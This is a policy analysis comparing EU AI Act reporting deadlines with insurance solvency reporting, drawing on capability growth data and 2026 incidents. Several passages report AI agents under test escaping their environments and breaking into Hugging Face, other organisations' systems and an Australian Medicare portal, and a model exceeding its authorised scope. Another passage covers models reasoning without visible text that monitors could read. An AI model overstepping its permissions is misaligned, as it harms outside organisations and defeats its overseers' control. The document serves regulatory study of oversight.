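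Insurers must also meet a lower floor, the Minimum Capital Requirement, normally between 25% and 45% of the SCR. They calculate it at least every quarter. An insurer that breaches it has one month to submit a finance plan and may lose its authorisation if it has not recovered within three months.

Insurers also send their supervisor quarterly figures on matters such as their investments and own funds, within five weeks of the end of the quarter. From 30 January 2027, the directive itself will set this limit. Figures for the quarter ending 31 March 2027 are due by 5 May, so on 4 May the supervisor's newest quarterly figures could be those of 31 December, 124 days earlier. Supervisors can exempt some insurers from part of this reporting, and small and non-complex insurers will have priority for exemptions.

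The quarterly figures are recent but come with little explanation. An insurer may compare its latest own funds with an SCR from the previous year, and a supervisor may receive the regular narrative report on an insurer's business, governance and capital only every three years. Between those reports, the ORSA is the main document in which the insurer explains its numbers. In the introduction to the 2025 directive, the European Parliament and Council acknowledged that insurers had still failed since Solvency II took effect, and they called for more consistent supervision.

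### Whether AI providers have a number like the SCR

No law defines a comparable number for AI providers. The computing power counted under the AI Act mostly stops changing once training ends, whatever people then do with the model. The risk tiers in a provider's Framework are a closer match, but each company defines its own, and a model could improve a great deal within one tier before the provider had anything new to declare.

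The best-known recent proposal comes from OpenAI. The blogger thezvi reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wants AI developers to compare their models by perplexity and use the figure in shared safety standards. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next word or word fragment of a text it hasn't seen. A perplexity of 8 means the model is about as uncertain as if it had to choose among eight equally likely words. A better model might reach 6.

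A developer can calculate such a number before a model has learned to act as an assistant, and unlike an exam, it has no upper limit on difficulty. But thezvi points out that it covers only pre-training, and that it depends on how each company divides text into fragments, which makes companies hard to compare. OpenAI also admits that it measured its models on a small amount of text.

According to OpenAI's figures, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar perplexity, though they were released almost three years apart. OpenAI made most of its progress in that period by training models further after pre-training and teaching them to reason, so a supervisor who relied on perplexity would have seen almost no change. Perplexity then improved greatly from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2.

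Even a perfect measure of an AI model's capability would provide only half of the information in a solvency ratio. The other half, the counterpart of an insurer's own funds, would have to measure how much the model's safeguards can withstand, and there is no accepted unit for that.

The closest thing to quarterly reporting so far is voluntary. In September 2026, OpenAI published internal measurements of how AI speeds up its research, and it updated them in November. The update, *Research acceleration*, argues that governments should require AI developers to track and publicly report such indicators.

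### How fast AI capabilities grow

The most widely used measure of progress is the time horizon. Bloom, Broadley and colleagues (2025), of the nonprofit evaluator METR, defined a model's 50% time horizon as how long humans typically take on tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. They timed people with relevant expertise on a set of software and research tasks, then had models attempt the same tasks. A two-hour horizon therefore refers to how long people take, and the model itself may finish in ten minutes or fail.

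In January 2026, METR (2026) estimated that the horizon of leading models had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with 109 days on its previous set of tasks. METR published another set on 20 November, with much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports a doubling time of about 3.6 months, or roughly 110 days, and says GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week. These figures are second-hand but in line with the earlier ones.

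Two other organisations give similar rates:

- The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, estimated in May 2026 that METR's horizon at an 80% success rate was doubling every 4.2 months.
- Epoch AI, a research group, combines many benchmarks into its Capabilities Index. In September 2026 it put the growth of the best score at 14 points a year. According to Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, about five points have corresponded to one doubling of the 80% horizon. That makes 2.8 doublings a year, or one every 4.3 months.

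The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because both estimates depend partly on METR's measurements.

If a horizon doubles every *d* days, it grows by a factor of 2^(*t*/*d*) in *t* days. For example, at 89 days per doubling, it doubles 182.5/89 ≈ 2.05 times in six months, so it grows by a factor of 2^2.05, or about 4.1. The table applies this formula to the Code's main intervals. Three weeks is the longest permitted delay for a Model Report, six months is the interval between updates, and 12 months is the interval between Framework assessments and between regular ORSAs.

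| Doubling time | After three weeks | After six months | After 12 months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 89 days | × 1.2 | × 4.1 | × 17 |
| 110 days | × 1.1 | × 3.2 | × 10 |
| Four months | × 1.1 | × 2.8 | × 8 |

If the best model had a horizon of 12 hours when a provider assessed its Framework, the best model a year later would have a horizon of 96 to about 206 hours, or about two to five working weeks. The three-week delay matters little by comparison. In the five business days a provider has to submit a confirmed update, the horizon would grow by about 6% at most.

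If AI providers had to report on the insurers' quarterly schedule, the AI Office's newest figures could still be 124 days old. A horizon that doubles every 89 days would grow 2.6-fold in that time.

These factors describe the best models available at each date. A model that its developer leaves unchanged doesn't become four times as capable in six months, although better tools and prompts can improve its performance. But the comparison with other models goes out of date, and so does the AI Office's knowledge of what the company can build.

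### How reliable these rates are

The doubling time is better established than any single horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, repeated METR's analysis while allowing for errors in the human completion times, such as failed attempts and times that METR had only estimated. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. A 10% error either way would put the 89-day doubling time between 80 and 98 days, so horizons would grow 3.6- to 4.9-fold in six months and 13- to 24-fold in a year.

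The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the people who did the tasks were unusually fast or slow. This error would affect all models alike, so it would hardly change the growth rate. But ErnestScribbler couldn't rule out that METR had recruited stronger people for the harder tasks, which could change the doubling time too.

A new set of tasks can also change the estimates for models already tested. When METR changed its tasks in January, its horizon estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, and its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. A rule that required a report whenever a model's horizon reached, say, ten hours would therefore have to specify the set of tasks, because otherwise a model could reach the threshold just because its evaluator had changed them.

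Measurements are least reliable for the newest models, where supervisors need them most. In May 2026 METR called time-horizon estimates above 16 hours unreliable because too few of its tasks at the time were long enough. Estimates below that limit could also be very uncertain. METR put the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). The longer tasks that METR added in November should help, but *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which presented that update, describes capabilities as getting harder to measure.

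The rate may be rising. According to thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR concluded in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that capabilities had advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. Doubling the pace squares the growth factor over a fixed interval. If a four-month doubling time became two months, the factor for six months would rise from 2.8 to 8, and the factor for a year from 8 to 64.

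There are good reasons not to base a timetable on that estimate. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and much of that evidence could be interpreted in more than one way. Naam notes that Anthropic was partly catching up with its competitors and cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that increased spending appears to explain much of the acceleration. But the estimate also rose when METR included models that Anthropic had not released. Model Reports mainly cover released models, so they could miss some of the fastest growth.

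### Why four times the time horizon is not four times the risk

A time horizon measures human working time, not danger, and each doubling doesn't always mean the same increase in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that two-minute tasks were almost as hard for the models as 30-minute tasks. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rose steadily with each doubling. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some 2024 models still had time horizons under 30 minutes, so part of the growth in time horizons since then probably reflects less progress than the doublings suggest.

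Benchmark tasks are also tidier than real work. Naam compares METR's benchmark with figures that Google and OpenAI have published about tasks their staff gave to AI. Models reached an 80% success rate only on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, even after he adjusted the OpenAI figure upwards for ambiguous instructions and faulty tools. Benchmark-based estimates were 41 and 33 times longer. If that gap stayed the same, the benchmark growth rates would still hold for real work. Naam argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than expected from the benchmark trend.

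OpenAI's figures at lower success rates suggest faster growth. From March to October 2026, the estimated success of its agents rose as follows:

| Human time needed | March | October |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

In both months, doubling the length of a task lowered the success rate by 10 or 11 percentage points. Over the seven months, the success rate rose by 22 or 23 points, enough to offset about two doublings. The length of task that agents could complete at a given success rate therefore doubled every three to four months, about the same as on METR's benchmark. This is a rough estimate from only two task lengths, and researchers may have changed the tasks they gave the agents. But together with Naam's result, it suggests that AI models are quickly learning to complete long tasks some of the time, and are becoming reliable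 much more slowly.

A model can pose a risk even if it completes a task only some of the time. A company needs a payroll agent to work nearly every time, but an attacker who can try 20 targets needs only one success. If a model succeeds in 10% of independent attempts, the chance of at least one success in 20 is 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88%.

A small improvement in a model's reliability can also make a large difference when a task has many steps. If an attack requires ten steps in a row and the model completes each with a probability of 80%, the attack succeeds in about 11% of attempts (0.8^10). At 95% per step, it succeeds in about 60%.

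Gains also vary across kinds of work. Epoch AI found faster progress on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, where developers can train models by trial and error because a computer can check the answers. It warns that other skills may not have sped up as much. METR's November update included tasks that require judgement, such as designing new AI evaluations. METR's staff considered none of the models' results on that task useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). But newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reached what METR calls "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

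Hacking is more like programming than like judging a research proposal, because an attacker quickly finds out whether an attack has worked. A Model Report's section on cyberattacks is therefore likely to go out of date sooner than its sections on some other risks, but the Code applies the same six-month period to all of them.

### When forecasts go out of date before the report does

A provider can partly make up for the age of a report by looking ahead in it. The Code of Practice requires the Model Report to describe how the provider intends to develop the model over the next six months, including with the help of other AI models. It must also describe how the capabilities of future versions and more advanced models may differ. Updates are also six months apart, so a good description in March could prepare the AI Office for most of what the provider releases by September.

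But recent forecasts by well-informed people have not always lasted that long. On 14 January 2026, Cotra predicted that the best 50% time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, up from about five. In February, Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours, which was more than half of the growth she expected for the whole year, measured in doublings. Early in March she wrote that her forecast already felt much too conservative, though she did not take the exact measurement literally because its confidence interval was wide.

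Forecasts were even further off for tasks that a model does without writing out its reasoning. Many developers monitor a model for safety by reading what it writes while it works, and a model that can do long tasks without writing gives them less to read. Using data up to April 2026, researchers had predicted that the 50% horizon for such tasks could exceed seven minutes by 2028 and would reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. In September, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, by the same team, put that model's horizon at probably 15 to 40 minutes. The UK AI Security Institute estimated 30 minutes, using only mathematics tasks.

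The measurement is rough because Astra solved almost all of the test's tasks. The full range runs from eight minutes to an hour, and even the lowest value exceeds the forecast for 2028. If a provider had used the April forecast in a Model Report to argue that staff could read most of a model's reasoning for the next two years, it would have had to revise the report after about five months.

### From "High" to "Critical" in seven months

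Under OpenAI's safety rules, the Preparedness Framework, for example, a model's hacking risk is "High" if it removes obstacles to large-scale cyber operations, for instance by automating attacks on reasonably well-protected targets. The risk is "Critical" if the model can, among other things, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help.

According to the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card*, OpenAI treated a release as High in this area for the first time on 5 February 2026, as a precaution. Just under seven months later, on 1 September, *Path to Astra* named GPT-6 Astra as OpenAI's first Critical model.

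Suppose a company with this record had completed each kind of report on 5 February:

- A yearly assessment would have been due again on 5 February 2027, 157 days after the Critical designation.
- A six-monthly update would have been due on 5 August 2026, 27 days before the designation. OpenAI announced on 7 August that it could not rule out the Critical level, so an update sent on the last permitted day could have missed even this warning.
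- A Model Report for the new model would have been due on release. The rollout began on 3 September, two days after the designation. With the full delay of 15 business days, the report could have arrived on 24 September.

The August update would have covered the February model, and it could have been entirely accurate. The AI Office would have learned about Astra from it only if the company had candidly described the more advanced models to come.

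The 208 days separate two company decisions and do not measure how fast the capability grew. Because OpenAI chose the High level as a precaution, GPT-5.3-Codex may have been only near the threshold, and the true distance between the two models may have been larger. OpenAI also released other models in between, and under the Code each would have called for its own report or update.

### Whether a six-month deadline fell between releases

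The table uses Anthropic's recent releases to show how the six-monthly deadline works for a frontier company. It includes models that led at least one widely followed measure, or raised its best score, when they were released. The last column assumes that time horizons double every 89 days.

| Model | Date | Days since previous | Growth in time horizon |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | – | – |
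| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | 73 | × 1.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 24 July 2026 | 169 | × 3.7 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1 September 2026 | 39 | × 1.4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 22 September 2026 | 21 | × 1.2 |

Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 each had the longest time horizon METR had measured up to then. Opus 5 scored 30% on a set of interactive puzzles where the best model had scored 0.5% in the spring (ARC Prize Foundation, *Claude Opus 5*, 2026). Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra were tied for first on the index of the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis until Opus 5.5 passed them both.

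No six-month deadline fell between two of these releases. The longest gap was the 169 days before Opus 5. An update on Opus 4.6 would have been due on 5 August, 12 days after Opus 5 appeared. During that gap, Anthropic also gave its Mythos Preview model to selected partners and, on 9 June, published a system card for two further models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

Other companies can be just as quick. In *AI #196*, thezvi reports that OpenAI had released Astra 6.2 by 26 November, at most 12 weeks after it began rolling out the original Astra. He reviews most new models in detail but had not yet found time to write about Astra 6.2's capabilities.

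At this pace, the pre-release requirement produces most of the reports. If Anthropic had placed all five models on the EU market under the Code, the AI Office would have received at least five Model Reports or updates in ten months, an average of one every 76 days. The count is the same whether each release was a new model or a change to an existing one. The six-monthly deadline would matter mainly for small, gradual upgrades.

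Frequent releases also leave less time to test each model. METR (2026) evaluated how Opus 5.5 might speed up AI research, using five tasks and 10 business days of access before the model's release. Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 were released only 21 days apart, so the access period took up most of the interval.

The six-monthly deadline might not have applied to Opus 4.5. If Anthropic had changed the model, an update would have been due on 24 May 2026. But by then Opus 4.6 had been available for more than three months, and Anthropic could have argued that Opus 4.5 was no longer among its most capable models. The Code does not specify how many models that group includes.

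## What happens when a capability jump appears before release?

When a developer finds a new capability in an unreleased model, the Code requires it to keep testing the model, reduce the risks and stop if they are unacceptable. But it doesn't have to send the AI Office a Model Report until release, which may be months away or may never happen. Until then, the AI Office learns about the capability mainly through a serious incident, an updated Framework or its own questions to the developer. In 2026, several incidents involved models that companies were still testing, and it is disputed whether the AI Act covers them.

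### Which duties apply before release

Under the Code (Samwald et al.), signatories assess and reduce risks "along the entire model lifecycle", including development before release, so several duties apply while only the company's own staff can use the model.

| Duty | What the provider must do before release | What the AI Office receives without asking |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Continuous assessment (Measure 1.2) | Run lighter tests at its trigger points and adjust its safeguards to the results | Nothing |
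| Decision to proceed (Measure 4.2) | Continue development or use only if it has found the risks acceptable | Nothing |
| Security (Commitment 6) | Protect the model against theft and unauthorised access | Nothing |
| Framework (Measures 1.3 and 1.4) | Keep it up to date | The new version, within five business days of confirmation |
| Serious incidents (Commitment 9) | Track, document and report them | An initial report within two to 15 days, then further reports |
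| Model Report (Commitment 7) | Prepare it | The report, normally by release day |

Measure 4.2 is the strongest of these on paper. A provider that finds an unreleased model's risks unacceptable must stop its engineers from using the model until it has reduced those risks. However, the Code requires a full assessment only before release, and it doesn't specify how often a provider must decide during training whether the risks are acceptable. A cautious provider would do a full assessment before its staff started using the model for everyday work, but others might rely on automated tests for months.

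The AI Act itself is narrower. Recital 97 exempts a company's own model if the company uses it only for internal processes that aren't essential to a product or service for others, and the use doesn't affect people's rights. A model that writes most of the code for a company's products is probably essential to them. It is less clear whether the exemption covers a model that only helps researchers design its successor.

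### A finding in June and a release in December

Suppose company C sells a model in the EU. On 15 June 2027, its staff discover that a new model, which they already use to write code, can break into well-protected computer networks. None of the company's earlier models could do this. Company C plans to release the new model on 1 December.

The company must account for the finding in its safeguards and decide whether its staff may keep using the model. As long as nobody suffers serious harm, it has no incident to report. If an engineer stops the model moments before it breaks into a real company's network, the Code doesn't require the company to report this near miss separately. The Model Report is due on 1 December, 169 days after the finding. At the growth rates in the previous section, the time horizon of the best models would increase by a factor of 2.6 to 3.7 in that time.

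The AI Office could learn of the jump sooner from two other documents. The first is the Framework, which includes the company's estimate of when it will exceed the highest risk tier it has reached so far. If the estimate was mid-2028 and the new model already exceeds that tier, the Framework is out of date. If company C confirmed a corrected version on 30 June, the AI Office would have it by 7 July. But the Code requires such updates "as appropriate", so the company could wait for the yearly assessment.

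The second document is the Model Report on the model that company C already sells, since the company has to look ahead to more advanced models in each update. If an update were due on 1 September, the AI Office could learn of the new capability 78 days after the finding. But no six-monthly update would be due if company C hadn't changed the older model.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that AI models they were testing had accessed other organisations' systems outside the test environment. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, an American platform that hosts AI models and datasets.

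OpenAI's technical report dates the attack to 11–13 July. Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic* gives 9 July as the start, perhaps because it counts from when the agents left the test environment. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI identified its own agents as the likely attackers on 20 July. If this was a serious cybersecurity breach, the Code's five-day deadline for an initial report was Saturday 25 July.

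OpenAI probably met that limit. It took public responsibility the week after Hugging Face's disclosure, according to Süddeutsche Zeitung's *OpenAI übernimmt Verantwortung für KI-Hackerangriff*. On 31 July, a Commission official said that OpenAI and Anthropic had informed the Commission before their incidents became public (The Indian Express's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*). OpenAI also filed a formal report, but its date isn't public.

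Most of the delay came before the time limit for reporting began, so a shorter limit would have made little difference. By its own dating, OpenAI took nine days from the start of the attack to identify its agents, and the victim noticed the attack before OpenAI did.

### Whether the AI Act covers a company's own tests

The AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, but not tests in real-world conditions. Constantin (2026), in *AI must remain under human direction*, reports that lawyers quoted in the press say this exemption puts the incidents beyond the Act's reach. According to Hardwareluxx, a Commission official disagrees, arguing that the Act can apply if a model breaks out of its test environment and this affects the EU market. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, considers the Hugging Face incident reportable under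 the Act but warns that future incidents may not be.

The Hugging Face case is relatively easy for the Commission. The Next Web reports that two models took part, one of them OpenAI's flagship, Sol. Customers can already use Sol, so an exemption for work done before release is hard to apply to it. The Commission's case would be weaker if both models had been unreleased and the victim had no European users.

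The other reports due also depend on whether Sol was on the EU market. If it was, the attack may have been a reason to update its Model Report. An unreleased model has no Model Report to update. The attack could still be a reason for the company to reassess its Framework, but the AI Office would receive the result only if the company changed the Framework.

The Code is clearer than the Act about incidents before release, since signatories promise to report them at any stage of a model's life. But companies sign the Code to show that they comply with the Act, so if the Act doesn't apply to a test, the AI Office probably can't fine a signatory for failing to report an incident during it.

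### The breaches that Anthropic found afterwards

Anthropic announced on 30 July that its models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations. Hardwareluxx reports that the company had searched more than 140,000 of its evaluation runs, apparently because of the Hugging Face attack. The models were supposed to work in closed environments, but a configuration error had left them connected to the internet.

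The evaluations went back to April, according to Anadolu Agency, so a breach could have gone unnoticed for more than three months. Even then, Anthropic wouldn't necessarily have missed the Code's reporting deadline, which runs only from when the provider becomes aware that its model was involved. The date Anthropic became aware isn't public.

The Code tries to prevent such late discoveries. Its introduction says companies need to keep track of relevant information before an incident, because it may be lost or overwritten by the time they learn of one. Anthropic evidently had good enough records to reconstruct what had happened, but it lacked a check that raised the alarm at the time.

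The models involved were Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model. A lawyer could therefore argue that the Act treats the three breaches differently depending on which model was running, which would be odd because the organisations suffered the same kind of intrusion. If Anthropic never released the internal model and built it from an earlier pre-training run, the incident report might be the AI Office's only notice that the model existed.

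### Incidents without a formal report

OpenAI has not formally reported every incident. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* describes two other cases. In one, independent researchers reported on 11 September that OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May. OpenAI replied that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information. It said it couldn't confirm the claim that they had looked for security flaws to exploit. In the other, OpenAI's agents had used a German-language website as an improvised discussion forum.

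A Commission spokesperson confirmed that the AI Office knew about the RubyGems case and was in contact with OpenAI, but had received no formal report. Euractiv suggests that OpenAI may be reading the duty to report "serious incidents" fairly narrowly, and notes that the law isn't entirely clear about how severe an incident must be to count.

The Act's definition of a serious incident, quoted by DLA Piper (2025), can be read narrowly. It covers deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. It doesn't mention cyberattacks. The Code does, but its glossary gives the Act's definitions priority wherever the two differ. So a company could argue that an intrusion that did no damage wasn't a serious incident, even if the same model could have done great damage elsewhere.

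On this reading, the AI Office would miss some of the most useful warnings. If an agent enters a system it shouldn't but does no harm, the company has still learned something about what the agent can and will do. Companies face little legal risk in reporting such cases, because the Code states that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, but they may still worry about their reputation. OpenAI has since announced an internal framework meant to speed up its incident reporting.

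### A portal outside the EU

The incident involving the portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, shows a different limit. An AI agent gained access to the portal in June 2026, and the Australian government was told on 10 September, 72 to 101 days later.

The Code's incident deadlines don't depend on where the harm occurs. If the developer was a signatory and considered the access a serious cybersecurity breach, it had to send the AI Office an initial report within five days of becoming aware of it. But if the Act's reach depends on effects on the EU market, as the Commission official suggested, it would be hard to say whether the Act covers an intrusion into an Australian health portal.

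Even a report to the AI Office might not have helped Australia. The Code requires providers to inform the AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities under EU law. It doesn't require them to warn other affected governments, although an initial report must include any steps the provider recommends to the authorities.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

GPT-6.1 Astra most resembles a capability jump that the company catches before release. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of the model because it hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

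Shelving the release is consistent with Measure 4.2, which forbids signatories to release models with unacceptable risks. The measure also covers internal use, so OpenAI would have had to decide separately whether its own staff could keep using the model. As the July incidents show, an agent that exceeds its permissions can harm outsiders even if the company never sells it.

OpenAI didn't have to submit a Model Report because it didn't release GPT-6.1. If the model came from the same pre-training run as GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI wouldn't have had to notify the Commission about it either. In that case, the AI Office could have learned of the problem from the press.

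The Code would still require OpenAI to update its Model Report on GPT-6 Astra if the test results suggested that the released version shared the problem and that OpenAI's earlier assessment was materially inaccurate, but not if the problem came only from the extra training.

Even a Model Report on the later Astra 6.2 might contain little about version 6.1, because the report has to compare a model only with others that the company has put on the market.

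### What the Commission asked in August 2026

The Commission couldn't compel either company to answer questions in July because its enforcement powers hadn't begun and the AI Office could only engage informally, as Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains. The Digital SME Alliance, which represents small technology companies, complained that Europe's response to the attack had been "silence", according to Soares (2026) in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*.

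The first formal requests for information probably went out on 24 August rather than 29 August, the other reported date, because Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, had confirmed by 26 August that the Commission had used its powers that week (Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). The requests would then have gone out 35 days after OpenAI identified its agents.

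They covered three subjects relevant to safety:

- security, including whether models run in environments that they can't break out of;
- evaluation by independent external experts;
- monitoring of how people use models after release.

The question about closed environments matters most here because it concerns what a company does with a model before anyone else can use it. According to Mätzler, companies whose models carry systemic risk also received questions about their duties under Article 55.

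The Commission hasn't named the recipients. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that they included OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the AI Office had found that the documents the two companies provided voluntarily were insufficient. Constantin repeats this report without having independently verified it. By mid-October, the Commission had not announced any finding that either company had broken the law.

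Mätzler notes that the first requests were titled "Simple request for information", which the Act distinguishes from requests the Commission makes by formal decision. If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate a model itself. Elisabetta Righini, a lawyer quoted by The Next Web, says that refusing an information request, giving misleading answers or blocking an evaluation can each lead to a fine.

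These powers could make the AI Office less dependent on companies' goodwill. The office sought access to Anthropic's Mythos model for months before the company agreed in June to share it. But a company might cite the exemption for research and testing to refuse access to a model it had never released.

None of the incident reports or answers to the August requests appears to be public. The Code's rule on publishing summaries doesn't cover incident reports, and the Act protects confidential information sent to the AI Office. Outsiders therefore have to rely on what companies, officials and journalists disclose.

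Requests also work better after an incident than before one. The AI Office knew what to ask about in August because the breaches were already public. Regularly asking each company about the most capable model it is testing would help the Office find changes that nobody outside the company has heard about.

### An insurer's trigger does not depend on a sale

An insurer must reassess its risks after a significant change in its risk profile, even if it has sold nothing new. Suppose an insurer moves €150 million of its €1 billion of investments from government bonds into shares. A fall in share prices would now cost it much more. If its ORSA policy sets a trigger at 10% of investments moving into another asset class, it has to carry out a non-regular ORSA and send its supervisor the report.

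For an AI developer, the nearest equivalent is a model that its staff have begun to use, which makes the company's activities riskier even though its products are the same. Under a rule like the insurers', company C would have to reassess its risks after the June finding and send the AI Office the result, whereas the Code requires only the reassessment.

The comparison is limited because an ORSA mainly covers risks to the insurer itself, and the attack on Hugging Face did not threaten OpenAI's ability to pay its bills. If lawmakers copied the insurers' trigger, they would have to define an AI developer's risk profile as the danger that all its models, including unreleased ones, pose to other people.

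Insurers also don't have to send their supervisor the preliminary work they do before a major decision. A model that exists only as a training plan is at a similar stage. But the risk is no longer hypothetical once engineers give the model access to the company's systems.

### Why release is still a good main checkpoint

There is a strong case for keeping the full report at release. Release may expand access to a model from a few thousand employees to millions of customers, some of whom will try to misuse it. Many of the dangers the Code covers, such as help with biological weapons, depend largely on who has access.

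Release also has a clear date that outsiders can check and the company wants to reach, whereas a capability may appear in one test and disappear in the next. A report on a half-trained model could be wrong within weeks. If the AI Office received a full report at every stage of training, its small staff would have less time for the models people use. Each report on an unreleased model would also be another document that thieves or foreign intelligence services could steal.

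The case of GPT-6.1 Astra partly supports this view. OpenAI tested the model, found a problem and didn't release it, and no regulator had to read a report first.

Release is arguably the wrong time to check for dangers that don't depend on customers. Hugging Face was attacked during a test, and if that test had involved only unreleased models, even a perfect report on release day would have come too late. A company can also use its most capable model internally for as long as it likes, and it has more reason to do so the more useful the model is for research. Under the present rules, the models that most change a company's abilities might therefore be the ones the AI Office knows least about.

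Incident reporting doesn't fill the gap either, because it begins only after something has gone seriously wrong. The 2026 cases were fairly mild. Hugging Face found no effect on other customer-facing models, datasets or software packages, according to Hardwareluxx. A more capable model could cause irreversible damage before anyone files the first incident report.

The reply makes a convincing case for an additional, shorter report, but not for moving the full Model Report to an earlier date. The shorter report would need its own clear starting point. The day staff start using the model for ordinary work would be easier to record and check later than the day a capability first appears, which depends on which tests the company happens to run.

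## What other reporting intervals have AI companies and US states adopted?

Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a report on the risks of its models, including some it hasn't released. OpenAI and Google DeepMind test models during development but publish results mainly at release. California requires large developers to send the state a summary of the risks from their internal use of AI, normally every three months. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside the companies, which could make some findings available without waiting for a report.

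### Anthropic's first rule: four times the effective compute

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is a voluntary set of safety rules that dates from September 2023. It originally made the date of a new assessment depend on how much a model had improved, as well as on the calendar. In the second version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), a model needed a comprehensive assessment if either of two things had happened since the last one:

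- effective compute had grown at least fourfold;
- six months' worth of further training and better prompting techniques had accumulated.

Effective compute combines the computing power used in training with improvements in training methods. If a company doubles its computing power and its methods become twice as efficient, effective compute grows fourfold. Small increases add up, because each new model is compared with the last one that had a full assessment. After four upgrades of 1.5 times each, effective compute has grown by a factor of 1.5^4, or about 5.1.

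The main advantage of such a trigger over a fixed interval is that assessments come sooner when progress speeds up. Suppose computing power and efficiency each triple in a year, so effective compute grows ninefold. A fourfold increase then takes about 7.6 months (log 4 / log 9 ≈ 0.63 of a year). If progress doubles in speed, effective compute grows 81-fold in a year and the next assessment is due after 3.8 months.

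But only the company can calculate the number that the trigger depends on, and that number leaves out some of what improves models. Anthropic had no metric for the effect of further training and prompting, so it used calendar time for those instead.

The time limit was originally three months. According to the policy's history (Anthropic, 2026), one round of evaluations finished three days late. Anthropic then extended the interval to six months because, it said, the shorter one led to rushed, lower-quality tests. The three-day delay hardly matters, and a rushed test can miss what a model can do. But the longer interval allows roughly one more doubling of the time horizon between assessments, at the rate METR measured for the period since 2024.

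### Why Anthropic moved to Risk Reports

Version 3 of the policy took effect on 24 February 2026 and introduced Risk Reports. Under earlier versions, a model that crossed a capability threshold required stronger safeguards. Anthropic (2026) explained that these thresholds were far more ambiguous than it had expected. In biology, for instance, its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results weren't strong evidence of high risk either. The company supported a laboratory trial to find out more, but such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they end.

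Any event trigger that depends on a capability is hard to apply, because an AI developer may spend months unsure whether the event has happened, whereas an insurer can usually date an acquisition or a fall in share prices. A Risk Report is due even if the tests are inconclusive.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July 2026, commits the company to a Risk Report every three to six months. The report must describe the threats, the evidence about each model, the safeguards and the remaining risk, and explain whether the benefits justify that risk. Anthropic doesn't publish a Risk Report with every release, because a separate document called a system card covers each release.

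The policy adds two event triggers, so its structure resembles the insurers' combination of regular and non-regular ORSAs. Anthropic has to publish an analysis of a single model:

- when it publicly releases a model that it considers significantly more capable than all those whose relevant risks it has already analysed in public;
- within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use could pose risks from misalignment or automated research that significantly exceed those of all such models.

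Misalignment here means that a model acts against the intentions of the people responsible for it. Automated research means that AI takes over or greatly speeds up the work of large research teams, especially those working on AI.

### Whether the Risk Reports have appeared on time

Anthropic's first two reports met the six-month interval. It linked to the first in its 24 February announcement and published the second on 14 August, 171 days later. The third is due by 14 February 2027.

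The second report covered the period up to 15 July, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. That was 30 days before publication, the longest gap that version 3.4 allows. Anthropic had introduced this allowance a week before the cut-off date, arguing that a report meant to remain useful for several months needs to be thorough, and that adding last-minute changes makes it harder to be thorough.

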